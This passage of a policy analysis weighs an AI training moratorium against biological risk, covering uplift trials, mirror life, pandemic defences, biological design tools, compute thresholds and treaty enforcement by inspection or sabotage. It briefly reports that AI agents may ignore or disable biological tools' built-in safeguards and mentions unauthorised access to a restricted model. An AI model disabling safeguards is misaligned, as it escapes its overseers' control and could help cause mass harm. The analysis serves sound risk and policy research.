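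Months after o3 had passed the test, the institute surveyed a different group of 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts and virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that their median estimate of the yearly risk was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. Perhaps the test was a worse sign of danger than the first group had assumed. The 77 forecasters also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more.

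*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives another estimate, in which AI help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the paper, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% depends on conditions that do not hold in late 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants imagined that frontier models had private weights and resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that major economies required DNA companies to screen orders and customers. Anyone can now download models only months behind the best, and US law does not require screening.

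### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

An AI that can answer questions about virology may not be able to teach a beginner to do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

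Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial cannot show whether AI gave a small benefit or none, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for those models and users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

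The results surprised the specialists. According to Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, and the median virologist had expected 40%. After learning the results, forecasters who took a second survey lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it.

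AI helps much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with hands-on lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier, though they cite a later analysis that disputes this.

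These trials provide only limited evidence about the risk during a moratorium. They tested novices, but people with some university training may gain more from an AI because they can ask better questions and spot more of its mistakes. The laboratory trial also used models that are now more than a year old. A moratorium beginning in 2027 would leave much stronger models in use, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with those.

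### What a moratorium would leave in place

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help in planning a biological attack than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, without laboratory work, in which people using Beam scored lower than people using Kimi K3. Reflection treated this as evidence about how much risk releasing Beam would add.

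The comparison makes sense for a single release, but the baseline rises when a company releases a more helpful model, because others can then compare their own models with that one. A moratorium would stop new training from raising the baseline further, but it would not lower it, because nobody can recall the models that people have already downloaded. A limit on training also would not stop users from getting more out of an old model by connecting it to search tools, other software and laboratory robots.

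Companies could do more about models they run on their own computers. They could keep improving filters, suspend suspicious users and withdraw a model that proved too dangerous. Testers would also have years to study the same models, instead of starting again with new ones every few months.

### Mirror life

Mirror organisms are a possible existential danger that requires no further progress in AI. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both, along with everything else in its cells. None exists, and scientists cannot yet make one.

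In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, warned in *Science* that nobody should try. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), argued that human, animal and plant immune systems might largely fail to recognise such bacteria, because immune defences depend on the shapes of molecules. The viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might not attack them either. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water like an invasive species, and the scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

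An engineered virus might never reach the most isolated groups. Mirror bacteria living in the environment could reach them without human carriers and could also destroy their crops.

Some scientists doubt that mirror life is so dangerous. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. The point about immune responses bears on the most important uncertainty, and researchers can test it without making a mirror organism. The point about antibiotics is less reassuring, because doctors could treat patients but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

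For the same reason, advanced AI might add little protection once mirror bacteria were loose. It could design new drugs quickly, but Adamala and colleagues think the main obstacle would be using countermeasures on a large enough scale. Prevention depends mainly on scientists and governments agreeing not to build the organisms. Such an agreement should be easier to reach than a ban on most dual-use research, because mirror bacteria have few foreseeable benefits and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them.

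Experts think creating the first mirror organism could become possible between about 2034 and 2054, 10 to 30 years after the 2024 warning. A ten-year AI moratorium beginning in 2027 would end near the start of that period, and a twenty-year one well inside it. A moratorium might push that period back by slowing biology in general.

Scientists have responded quickly. Two members of the group wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and several American funders have ruled out supporting such work. But in *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) saw no sign that major scientific bodies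 would impose a moratorium soon, and researchers still disagree about which earlier steps to forbid.

In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for an international forum to set "red lines" and warned that falling costs could increase the number of people able to try to create mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States begin with China, commit publicly to never building mirror life and avoid secrecy that might start a race. It argues that restrictions must come before the first organism is created, since that organism might be impossible to contain. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, which might help to enforce a ban but would not stop an outbreak.

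### Defences that do not need advanced AI

Several pandemic defences already work well enough to deploy or test on a large scale. The costs and times below are rough estimates for the United States, based on current prices and the speed of past programmes.

| Defence | Present use | Approximate cost | Time to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Many leading companies do it voluntarily | Low; free software exists | 1–3 years after a law passes |
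| Reusable respirators for essential workers | Small reserves | $2 billion for 60 million people | 2–5 years |
| Sequencing wastewater for unknown pathogens | Pilot sites | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year | 3–5 years |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps in shared buildings | A few buildings | Tens of billions of dollars | About 10 years |

DNA companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and later made it a condition of federal research funding. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) explains that an executive order in May 2025 overrode that requirement and left the policy's future uncertain. The order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the rules. More than a year later, congressional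 researchers could not tell whether the office had revised them, according to Legis1 (2026).

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make screening compulsory. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and notes that many leading American firms already meet such standards, so the bill would mainly affect other firms. An attacker could still look for a supplier in a country without rules. Harvard's Belfer Center therefore proposes licensing sensitive laboratory equipment and extending screening through treaties. Screening would do little against accidents or a state programme with its own equipment.

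Respirators protect people from any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. A reusable rubber model costs about $30 and can last for months of daily use, so a country could keep one for every person who runs its hospitals, power stations, farms and water supply. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million disposable N95 respirators, but officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion.

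Many cities already test sewage for known viruses. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could also reveal a new one, but this costs more because most of that material comes from harmless bacteria. The extra warning time from earlier detection depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every three days, finding a virus when 1 person in 1,000 has caught it, instead of 1 in 100, gives about ten more days to respond. If they double every month, it gives more than three extra months. Sequencing would therefore be most valuable against an infection that spread slowly before making people ill.

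Far-ultraviolet light inactivates microbes in the air, and at permitted doses it appears to do little harm to skin or eyes. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that it cut airborne bacteria by about 98%. Engineers still need to learn how much infection the lamps prevent in real buildings and how to manage the ozone they produce. The lamps cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each, and manufacturers make few of them. Better ventilation and ordinary air filters are available now and would reduce some of the same risk.

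Vaccine development depends less on advanced AI than one might expect. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, then spent eleven months on trials, manufacturing and approval. Better AI might have improved the design or sped up the trials, but most of the delay came after the design stage. An international coalition of vaccine funders wants to cut the process to 100 days by preparing vaccine designs, trial sites and factories in advance. But in August 2025 the US health department ended about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes.

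### Whether ten more years would help attackers or defenders

On the pessimistic view, defences need funding every year, while knowledge spreads without any. An attacker has to succeed only once and can wait until defences are weak. Governments cut pandemic spending soon after Covid-19, and American DNA screening is still voluntary sixteen years after the first guidance. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2026 that the US biosecurity system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. A delay would also postpone any help advanced AI might give with disease surveillance and treatment. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends that the United States fund this work.

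The optimistic case is that the most useful defences are physical and would take years to manufacture and install however capable AI becomes. Their effects also multiply. If each infected person would normally infect three others, clean air that halved transmission and respirators that halved it again would reduce that number to 0.75, and the outbreak would shrink even if the pathogen were new. Real measures would rarely be that effective everywhere, but even partial protection would give more time to develop a vaccine. Meanwhile, a moratorium would keep attackers from gaining access to stronger general models.

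If the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths started at 0.3% and doubled steadily every decade, the chance of at least one over twenty years would be 12%. If defences instead halved the annual risk every decade, the chance would be about 3%. Only a small share of such epidemics would threaten humanity's survival, but the same defences would help against the worst airborne ones.

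Without a delay, both attackers and defenders would get stronger AI during those years. A moratorium could therefore lower pandemic risk at first, because attackers can use a new model immediately, while new vaccines and air systems take years. This benefit would shrink as biological skills spread and people learned to get more from older models. On current policies, attackers would probably gain more than defenders from a second decade of delay. Governments could change that with compulsory screening, respirators and wastewater sequencing, which would cost a few billion dollars and could all be in place within about five years.

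## Biological design tools and other narrow AI that a moratorium could leave out

Most moratorium proposals would leave narrow AI legal, including the biological design tools that researchers use to look for medicines and vaccines. Some of these tools might also help a skilled person design a more dangerous pathogen. A limit on training computation is a poor way to tell the helpful tools from the dangerous ones. The limit in MIRI's draft treaty would cover some of the largest scientific models but miss smaller ones that may be more dangerous.

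### What the tools take in and produce

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Design models work in the opposite direction. A researcher chooses a site that a medicine should block, such as part of a cancer cell's surface, and the model proposes proteins that should stick to it. The researcher then orders DNA that codes for the most promising candidates and tests the proteins in a laboratory.

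Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, can process up to a million letters of DNA at once. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other life. It learned to predict each letter from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts words.

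Researchers can use those predictions to judge whether a mutation is harmful by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a sequence with and without it. If the mutation makes the sequence much less probable, it has probably damaged something that evolution preserved. Evo 2 can identify harmful mutations this way in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without training specific to that gene.

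Evo 2 can also generate new DNA, one letter at a time. It has produced sequences as long as a small bacterial genome, in which nearly 70% of the genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for its predecessor. Brixi and colleagues checked these genomes only on a computer, so nobody knows whether a cell could survive with one.

### How much the tools help now

In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using versions of Evo to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the team started from, so the method might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The work also showed that AI can design a whole virus, although this was one of the simplest viruses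 known, and experts chose the template, filtered the designs and did the laboratory work.

Progress since then has been gradual. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that researchers have used the open-source tool RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind to their targets about as tightly as antibody medicines do. But biological models are still poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and at handling cases unlike their training data. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk, which becomes a leading concern when the user can also get DNA made.

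People still have to make and test what the tools design. GPT-5 has planned and run 36,000 experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks's automated laboratory, but such laboratories can automate only particular procedures. The experts NTI interviewed think this could change in two to five years, if models design molecules, robots test them and the results retrain the models in a continuous cycle. A lack of hands-on skill would then be less of an obstacle for drug developers and attackers. A long moratorium that exempted narrow AI and laboratory robots would probably not prevent this.

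For now, biological design tools appear to help experts much more than beginners. Their main danger is therefore that they could help experts make a worse pathogen than anyone could make without them, while general models could increase the number of people able to make a pathogen.

### Which tools a compute threshold would stop

Developers usually estimate training computation as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of units of data, which for Evo 2 are letters of DNA. The factor of six covers two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to learn from it. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, so its training took about 6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion, or 2.25 × 10^24, operations.

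The table compares eight biological models with three rules. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval above 10^22. The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that the protein model xTrimo used six times the lower threshold. The order did not ban such models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

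The figures for the two smaller versions of Evo 2 come from the formula above. Those for ESM3, xTrimo and the other Evo models come from Brixi and colleagues. The figures for EDEN come from its developer, Basecamp Research, and those for ESMC come from AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*.

| Model | Training operations | MIRI's draft, without an exemption | 10^23 line for biological data | 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
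| Evo 2, largest version | 2.25 × 10^24 | Banned | Report | Not covered |
| EDEN, largest version | 1.95 × 10^24 | Banned | Report | Not covered |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned | Report | Not covered |
| xTrimo, largest version | 6 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Report | Not covered |
| ESMC 6B | 2.4 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Report | Not covered |
| Evo 2, middle version | 9.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval | Not covered | Not covered |
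| Evo 1 | 1.3 × 10^22 | Needs approval | Not covered | Not covered |
| Evo 2, smallest version | 6.6 × 10^21 | Allowed | Not covered | Not covered |

The usual threshold of 10^26 operations would affect none of these models. Evo 2 used 44 times less computation than that. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest protein and DNA language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would go from Evo 2's level to the threshold in about three years. It may take longer, since EDEN came out almost a year after Evo 2 and used slightly less computation.

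MIRI's draft would prevent developers from training Evo 2, EDEN or ESM3 again, though people could keep using the existing versions. ESM3 used only 7% more training compute than the draft would allow. If training biological models became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI assumes for language models, developers could train a model as capable as Evo 2 within the limit after about nine months.

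None of these thresholds is a good measure of how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that reported training computation ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and that progress depends more on good data than on computation. Small tools built for one task often do it better than large general ones. Evo 2 used more training computation than any other model in the table, yet it is nearly useless for human viruses because its developers excluded them from the training data. A far smaller model trained on pathogen data could be more dangerous and still fall below every threshold.

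### What the moratorium proposals exempt

MIRI's draft treaty has two exemptions that could cover biology. The treaty's technical body could authorise training for medical technology, even above 10^24 operations, if it supervised the work. The draft also permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery and medical diagnosis, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive abilities. A successor to Evo 2 might therefore be legal, but the United States or China could veto the exemption.

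The exemption could still be slow to use. For any training above 10^22 operations, Scher and colleagues would require developers to give inspectors access to all their code and data, and to use only techniques on an approved list. Evo 2 used a new kind of neural network, which would have needed approval first.

The draft treaty would restrict only research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. A small model that helped someone design a pathogen would do neither. To restrict such models, governments would need another rule or would have to persuade the technical body to refuse approval on biological grounds. The body could do that only for models above the monitoring threshold.

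PauseAI also exempts narrow AI, and every model in the table falls below its 10^25 limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes internationally enforced limits on computation. He is most concerned about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Evo 2 is narrow by that standard, since it cannot hold a conversation, write software or pursue a goal.

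Some models would be harder to classify. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a frontier model built for biology and drug discovery that can connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. A company could present a successor to GPT-Rosalind as medical AI, but training a language model to reason better about biology might also make it better at other things. Exempting models based on their purpose would encourage companies to describe them this way. If the exemption depended instead on what a model could do, regulators would have to test its general abilities, which is harder than counting the operations used to train it.

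### The case for an exemption and the case against

The tools already help researchers find possible medicines. Biohub (2026), a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, has released open models that design proteins which bind to their targets in laboratory experiments. Basecamp Research says its vaccine model can find promising targets on a new pathogen in minutes instead of several weeks. That would have saved little time with Covid-19, but it could help against a pathogen that scientists knew less about. Narrow AI could also help detect engineered sequences in wastewater or DNA orders. If a moratorium stopped this work, people would have fewer defences against pandemics during the delay.

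The case against leaving these tools out of a moratorium starts from the same abilities. Zakaria (2026) warns in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that models made for medicine could help people develop new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures. The need for expertise used to limit this danger, because users had to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write code and interpret the results.

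General AI agents can now do some of that work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the leading AI companies' joint safety body, cites tests in which agents chose and operated biological tools. Agents may also ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards, or help a user rebuild a restricted tool from published research. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that agents can already use standard biology software by themselves and forecasts that they will design new proteins as they improve.

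If a moratorium left those agents in use and exempted design tools, the old agents would get better tools every year. Judging each new tool on its own would miss part of the danger, because an agent might make a difficult tool easy for a beginner to use.

Even so, a blanket ban on these tools would be a mistake. Epoch AI counted 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, and nearly half design proteins or small molecules, mostly for ordinary medical research. Only a minority deal with pathogens. Exempting the rest would keep most of the medical benefit, but governments would need some way other than computation to identify the pathogen models.

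### Safeguards and rules that do not depend on computation

Few developers have tried to identify the minority of tools that are dangerous. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index that scored 57 leading tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% (13 tools) had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those (eight tools) were fully open source. The index counts easy access as part of a tool's risk, so one would expect many of the high scorers to be open. RAND is now working on a successor, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

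In Epoch AI's larger survey, 95% of frontier language models had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Many of the others probably don't need safeguards. But developers had documented a risk assessment for only 2.5% of all the models surveyed, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the developers assessed the risks.

**Controlling training data.** The best-documented example is Evo 2, whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. Brixi and colleagues then found no correlation between the model's predictions and how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked. When they tried to make it produce proteins from these viruses, the results were effectively random. Anyone can download the model, and Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might undo the protection.

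Data controls could be quite narrow. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, only 38 (about 4%) used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. General databases also contain viral sequences, so controls that covered those too would affect more models. Governments cannot withdraw data that thousands of people already have, but they could restrict new experimental results that show which changes make a pathogen more dangerous. It is uncertain whether this would be enough. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that a model might learn much the same things from related organisms, since all life shares ancestors.

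**Managing access.** A developer can keep a model on its own computers and let only approved researchers use it, as Google DeepMind does with its protein designer AlphaProteo. This also lets the developer watch for suspicious requests. Biohub put safeguards on its web platform, but after a risk assessment it released the weights of its structure predictor ESMFold2, and the safeguards don't apply to anyone who runs the model elsewhere. Managed access can also fail. NTI cites reports that unauthorised people got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes a gentler option for the United Kingdom, in which the government would start by assessing the tools' risks and agreeing voluntary guidelines with industry.

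**Screening DNA orders** applies whichever tool someone used, but design tools can make it harder. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a test of the software that DNA companies use for screening. The team used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, without making any of them, and checked whether the software would still recognise them. One program missed more than three-quarters of the redesigned versions. After an update, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that computer models rated most likely to work. The remaining 3% is a reason not to rely on screening alone, and the programs will need more updates as design tools improve. Analysts cited by NTI worry that the Senate bill on compulsory screening has a similar weakness because it relies on resemblance to known sequences. They recommend exploring software that predicts what a sequence does. Such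 software is narrow biological AI, so a moratorium without an exemption could weaken screening.

No single measure would be enough. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine measures, including protecting sensitive tools and datasets and making materials harder to get. Of the three approaches above, screening would reduce risk the most during a moratorium, because it also works against people using models that nobody can withdraw. Data controls and managed access would mainly limit the risk from new tools.

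### Military and cyber AI

A moratorium would probably not restrict narrow military AI, because such AI does not bring superintelligence much closer and armed forces would resist giving it up. MIRI's draft would also allow less intrusive inspection of sensitive military and intelligence data centres, though inspectors would still need to confirm that nobody was training banned models there.

An exemption for narrow cyber AI matters less, because the AI models best at finding security flaws, such as Mythos Preview, are general-purpose. NTI warns that AI's ability to find such flaws could threaten high-containment laboratories, vaccine infrastructure, and biological databases. A cyberattack could therefore make a pandemic more likely or harder to stop, even if nobody used a biological design tool.

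### Where money, chips and researchers would go

A ban on training frontier models would leave AI companies with money, chips and staff that they could no longer use for their main work. Biology is an obvious field for them to move into, and some have already started. In 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that uses AI to look for drugs, and OpenAI has partnerships with biotechnology companies. R&D World's *Basecamp Research partners with Anthropic, NVIDIA* describes a project to expand the known genetic data on Earth's species by orders of magnitude.

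Spare chips alone would make little difference to biological design tools. A training run of 10^26 operations uses enough computation to train Evo 2 about 44 times, but biologists do not have 44 times as much good data. Much of the spare capacity would probably go to running existing models for customers.

Money could make more difference by paying for data. Basecamp Research spent five years collecting DNA at more than 150 locations in 28 countries to train EDEN. With the budgets of AI companies, such collection could go much faster, as could testing thousands of designs in automated laboratories. This work would help vaccine developers, but it might also produce the data on dangerous pathogens that design tools now lack, unless the companies agreed not to collect it.

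Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If one in ten moved to biology, the field would gain 500 people with rare experience of training very large models. Such moves already happen. For example, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked on Evo 2 as an independent researcher before returning to the company.

MIRI's draft provides for monitoring where former AI researchers work and would allow auditors to be placed in organisations that once did AI research. It cites the precedent of the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. A similar programme could pay AI researchers to work on vaccines, DNA screening or the detection of new pathogens. Nobody has estimated how many would move into biology without such a programme, or how many would choose work that increased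 biological risk. The effect would depend partly on pay, since universities produce most published biological models and cannot match AI companies' salaries.

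## How enforcing an AI pause could affect war and arms control

The great powers could raise the risk of nuclear war if they enforced an AI pause by sabotage or bombing. This might add more risk than the extra years of waiting for advanced AI. Inspections and regular talks could lower the risk of nuclear war. Biological risk would change less, because inspectors who count AI chips would not find a secret weapons laboratory, and the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors.

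### From suspicion to punishment

Suppose that during a moratorium, intelligence analysts notice a windowless building with a 300-megawatt power supply, enough to run roughly 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its owner says that it smelts aluminium. Analysts could check electricity records, look for cooling equipment in satellite images and try to trace missing chips, but they might still have to judge on incomplete evidence.

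If cheating were rare, most alarms could be false. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of cheating each year, and inspectors detect 80% of real cheating but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when the country complies. The chance of an alarm in any year would be 6.5% (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05), and only about a quarter of alarms would be genuine. If visits to suspicious sites cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, about three-quarters would be genuine.

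The accused government might refuse a visit even if it were innocent, for instance because the building held codebreaking computers. Such disputes can last for years. An opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In four years, effective computation would grow 10,000-fold at the recent pace of AI progress. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but no member has ever used this right.

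If the evidence held up, other countries could cut off the violator's supply of chips and then impose wider sanctions. Neither would stop a project that already had its chips. The Security Council could not authorise anything stronger against the most likely suspects, since the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. The remaining options are sabotage and force, and MIRI's draft treaty would let members use sabotage as a last resort. Yudkowsky went further in a 2023 article for *Time*, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He holds this view because he is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who put the risk from AI at 5% would have much less reason to accept a risk of nuclear war.

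Governments have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but neither attacked. Bombing doesn't always end a programme. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret effort to enrich uranium.

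A strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre might also hit computers that its armed forces use for early warning or communications. Its leaders could then conclude that a nuclear attack was imminent. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems "entanglement".

If a moratorium caused one serious confrontation between nuclear-armed states every ten years, and each had a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war, enforcement would add 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of nuclear war. That is nearly as much as the 0.25% annual risk implied by the experts' forecast for a nuclear war that kills more than ten million people. With one confrontation every fifty years and a 0.5% chance of war each time, enforcement would add only 0.01 percentage points. Nobody knows which figures are more accurate, but better inspections would reduce both the number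 of confrontations and the chance that leaders misread one.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals could hold each other back without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return.

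Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that tries to build superintelligence alone. It could lose control of the system and endanger every other country, or keep control and perhaps gain the power to make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Either way, a rival has a strong reason to stop the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, the first state does not try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

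Barnett and Scher analyse a similar scenario, which they call Threat of Sabotage. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium, compared with low for both under an agreed Halt. They also point out that AI companies would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough that foreign governments could watch their progress and interfere. If security were too weak, someone might steal a model and use it to help make a pathogen, so relying on sabotage could also raise biological risk.

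MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government has to act before it has suffered any harm, based on its judgement of how close a rival is to a dangerous system. It may start an unnecessary conflict if it acts too early, or find the project too advanced to stop if it waits. Satellites can't detect better algorithms, and a company can keep copies of a model's weights in many places, so destroying one data centre might gain little time.

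A defender of MAIM can reply that sabotage need only make a bid for dominance unattractive, not impossible. Frontier training still needs many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. To reduce the risk of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These precautions would help, but giving rivals that access requires much of the cooperation that a treaty would.

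The risk depends mainly on whether governments would have to carry out their threats. If the threat of sabotage alone held back AI projects for twenty years, the danger might be lower than in an open race. But suppose governments had to act, and each attack delayed a project by one year and had a 0.5% chance of leading to nuclear war. Twenty years of delay would then take about twenty attacks, with a combined risk of 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. That is about twice the 4.9% ordinary risk of nuclear war that the experts' forecast implies for the same period.

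### Counting chips and counting uranium

Inspectors could prevent some of these crises by showing that a suspected country was keeping its promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done this for nuclear material for decades. AI chips would be easier to check than nuclear material in some ways and harder in others.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | The amount and enrichment of uranium and plutonium | The number of chips and what they are computing |
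| Amount that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, for roughly one bomb | No fixed amount; it falls as algorithms improve |
| Physical traces | Radioactive particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth | Electricity use and waste heat, which many industries share |
| New supply | Mines and enrichment plants in many countries | One company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines |
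| Switching from permitted to forbidden use | Reactor fuel needs further enrichment | The same chips can serve customers one week and train a model the next |

ASML makes only about 60 of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce advanced chips each year, and charges $200 million to $400 million for each. Governments could therefore track new chip production more easily than they can track centrifuge parts, which several countries make. Chips already in use are harder to track because nobody kept a full register of sales.

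Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips, or 150,000 of every ten million H100s. At half their peak speed, those 150,000 chips could carry out 10^26 operations in about 15 days. One training run of that size would not produce a superintelligence, but a country that discovered that many chips were unaccounted for could not rule out a serious violation.

Iraq showed the danger of checking only what a government declares. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites while it ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at the same location. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency created the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI treaty would need similar access from the start. Military data centres would be the hardest case, because governments would not want inspectors to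 learn what else the computers were used for.

### An AI "breakout time" modelled on the Iran deal

Inspectors need enough time to act on what they find. A proposal that circulated shortly before the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would design an AI pause around this requirement. Negotiators designed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal the same way. They estimated Iran's "breakout time", how long it would need to make enough material for one bomb if it abandoned its commitments. They raised this time from two or three months to at least a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges, uranium stock and enrichment level.

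For AI, the breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-funded team needed to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. Under the proposal, an AI is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable people to carry out biological attacks. The proposed breakout time is at least two to three years. AI progress is hard to predict, so a planned three years might turn out to be one, but that would still give governments some time to react.

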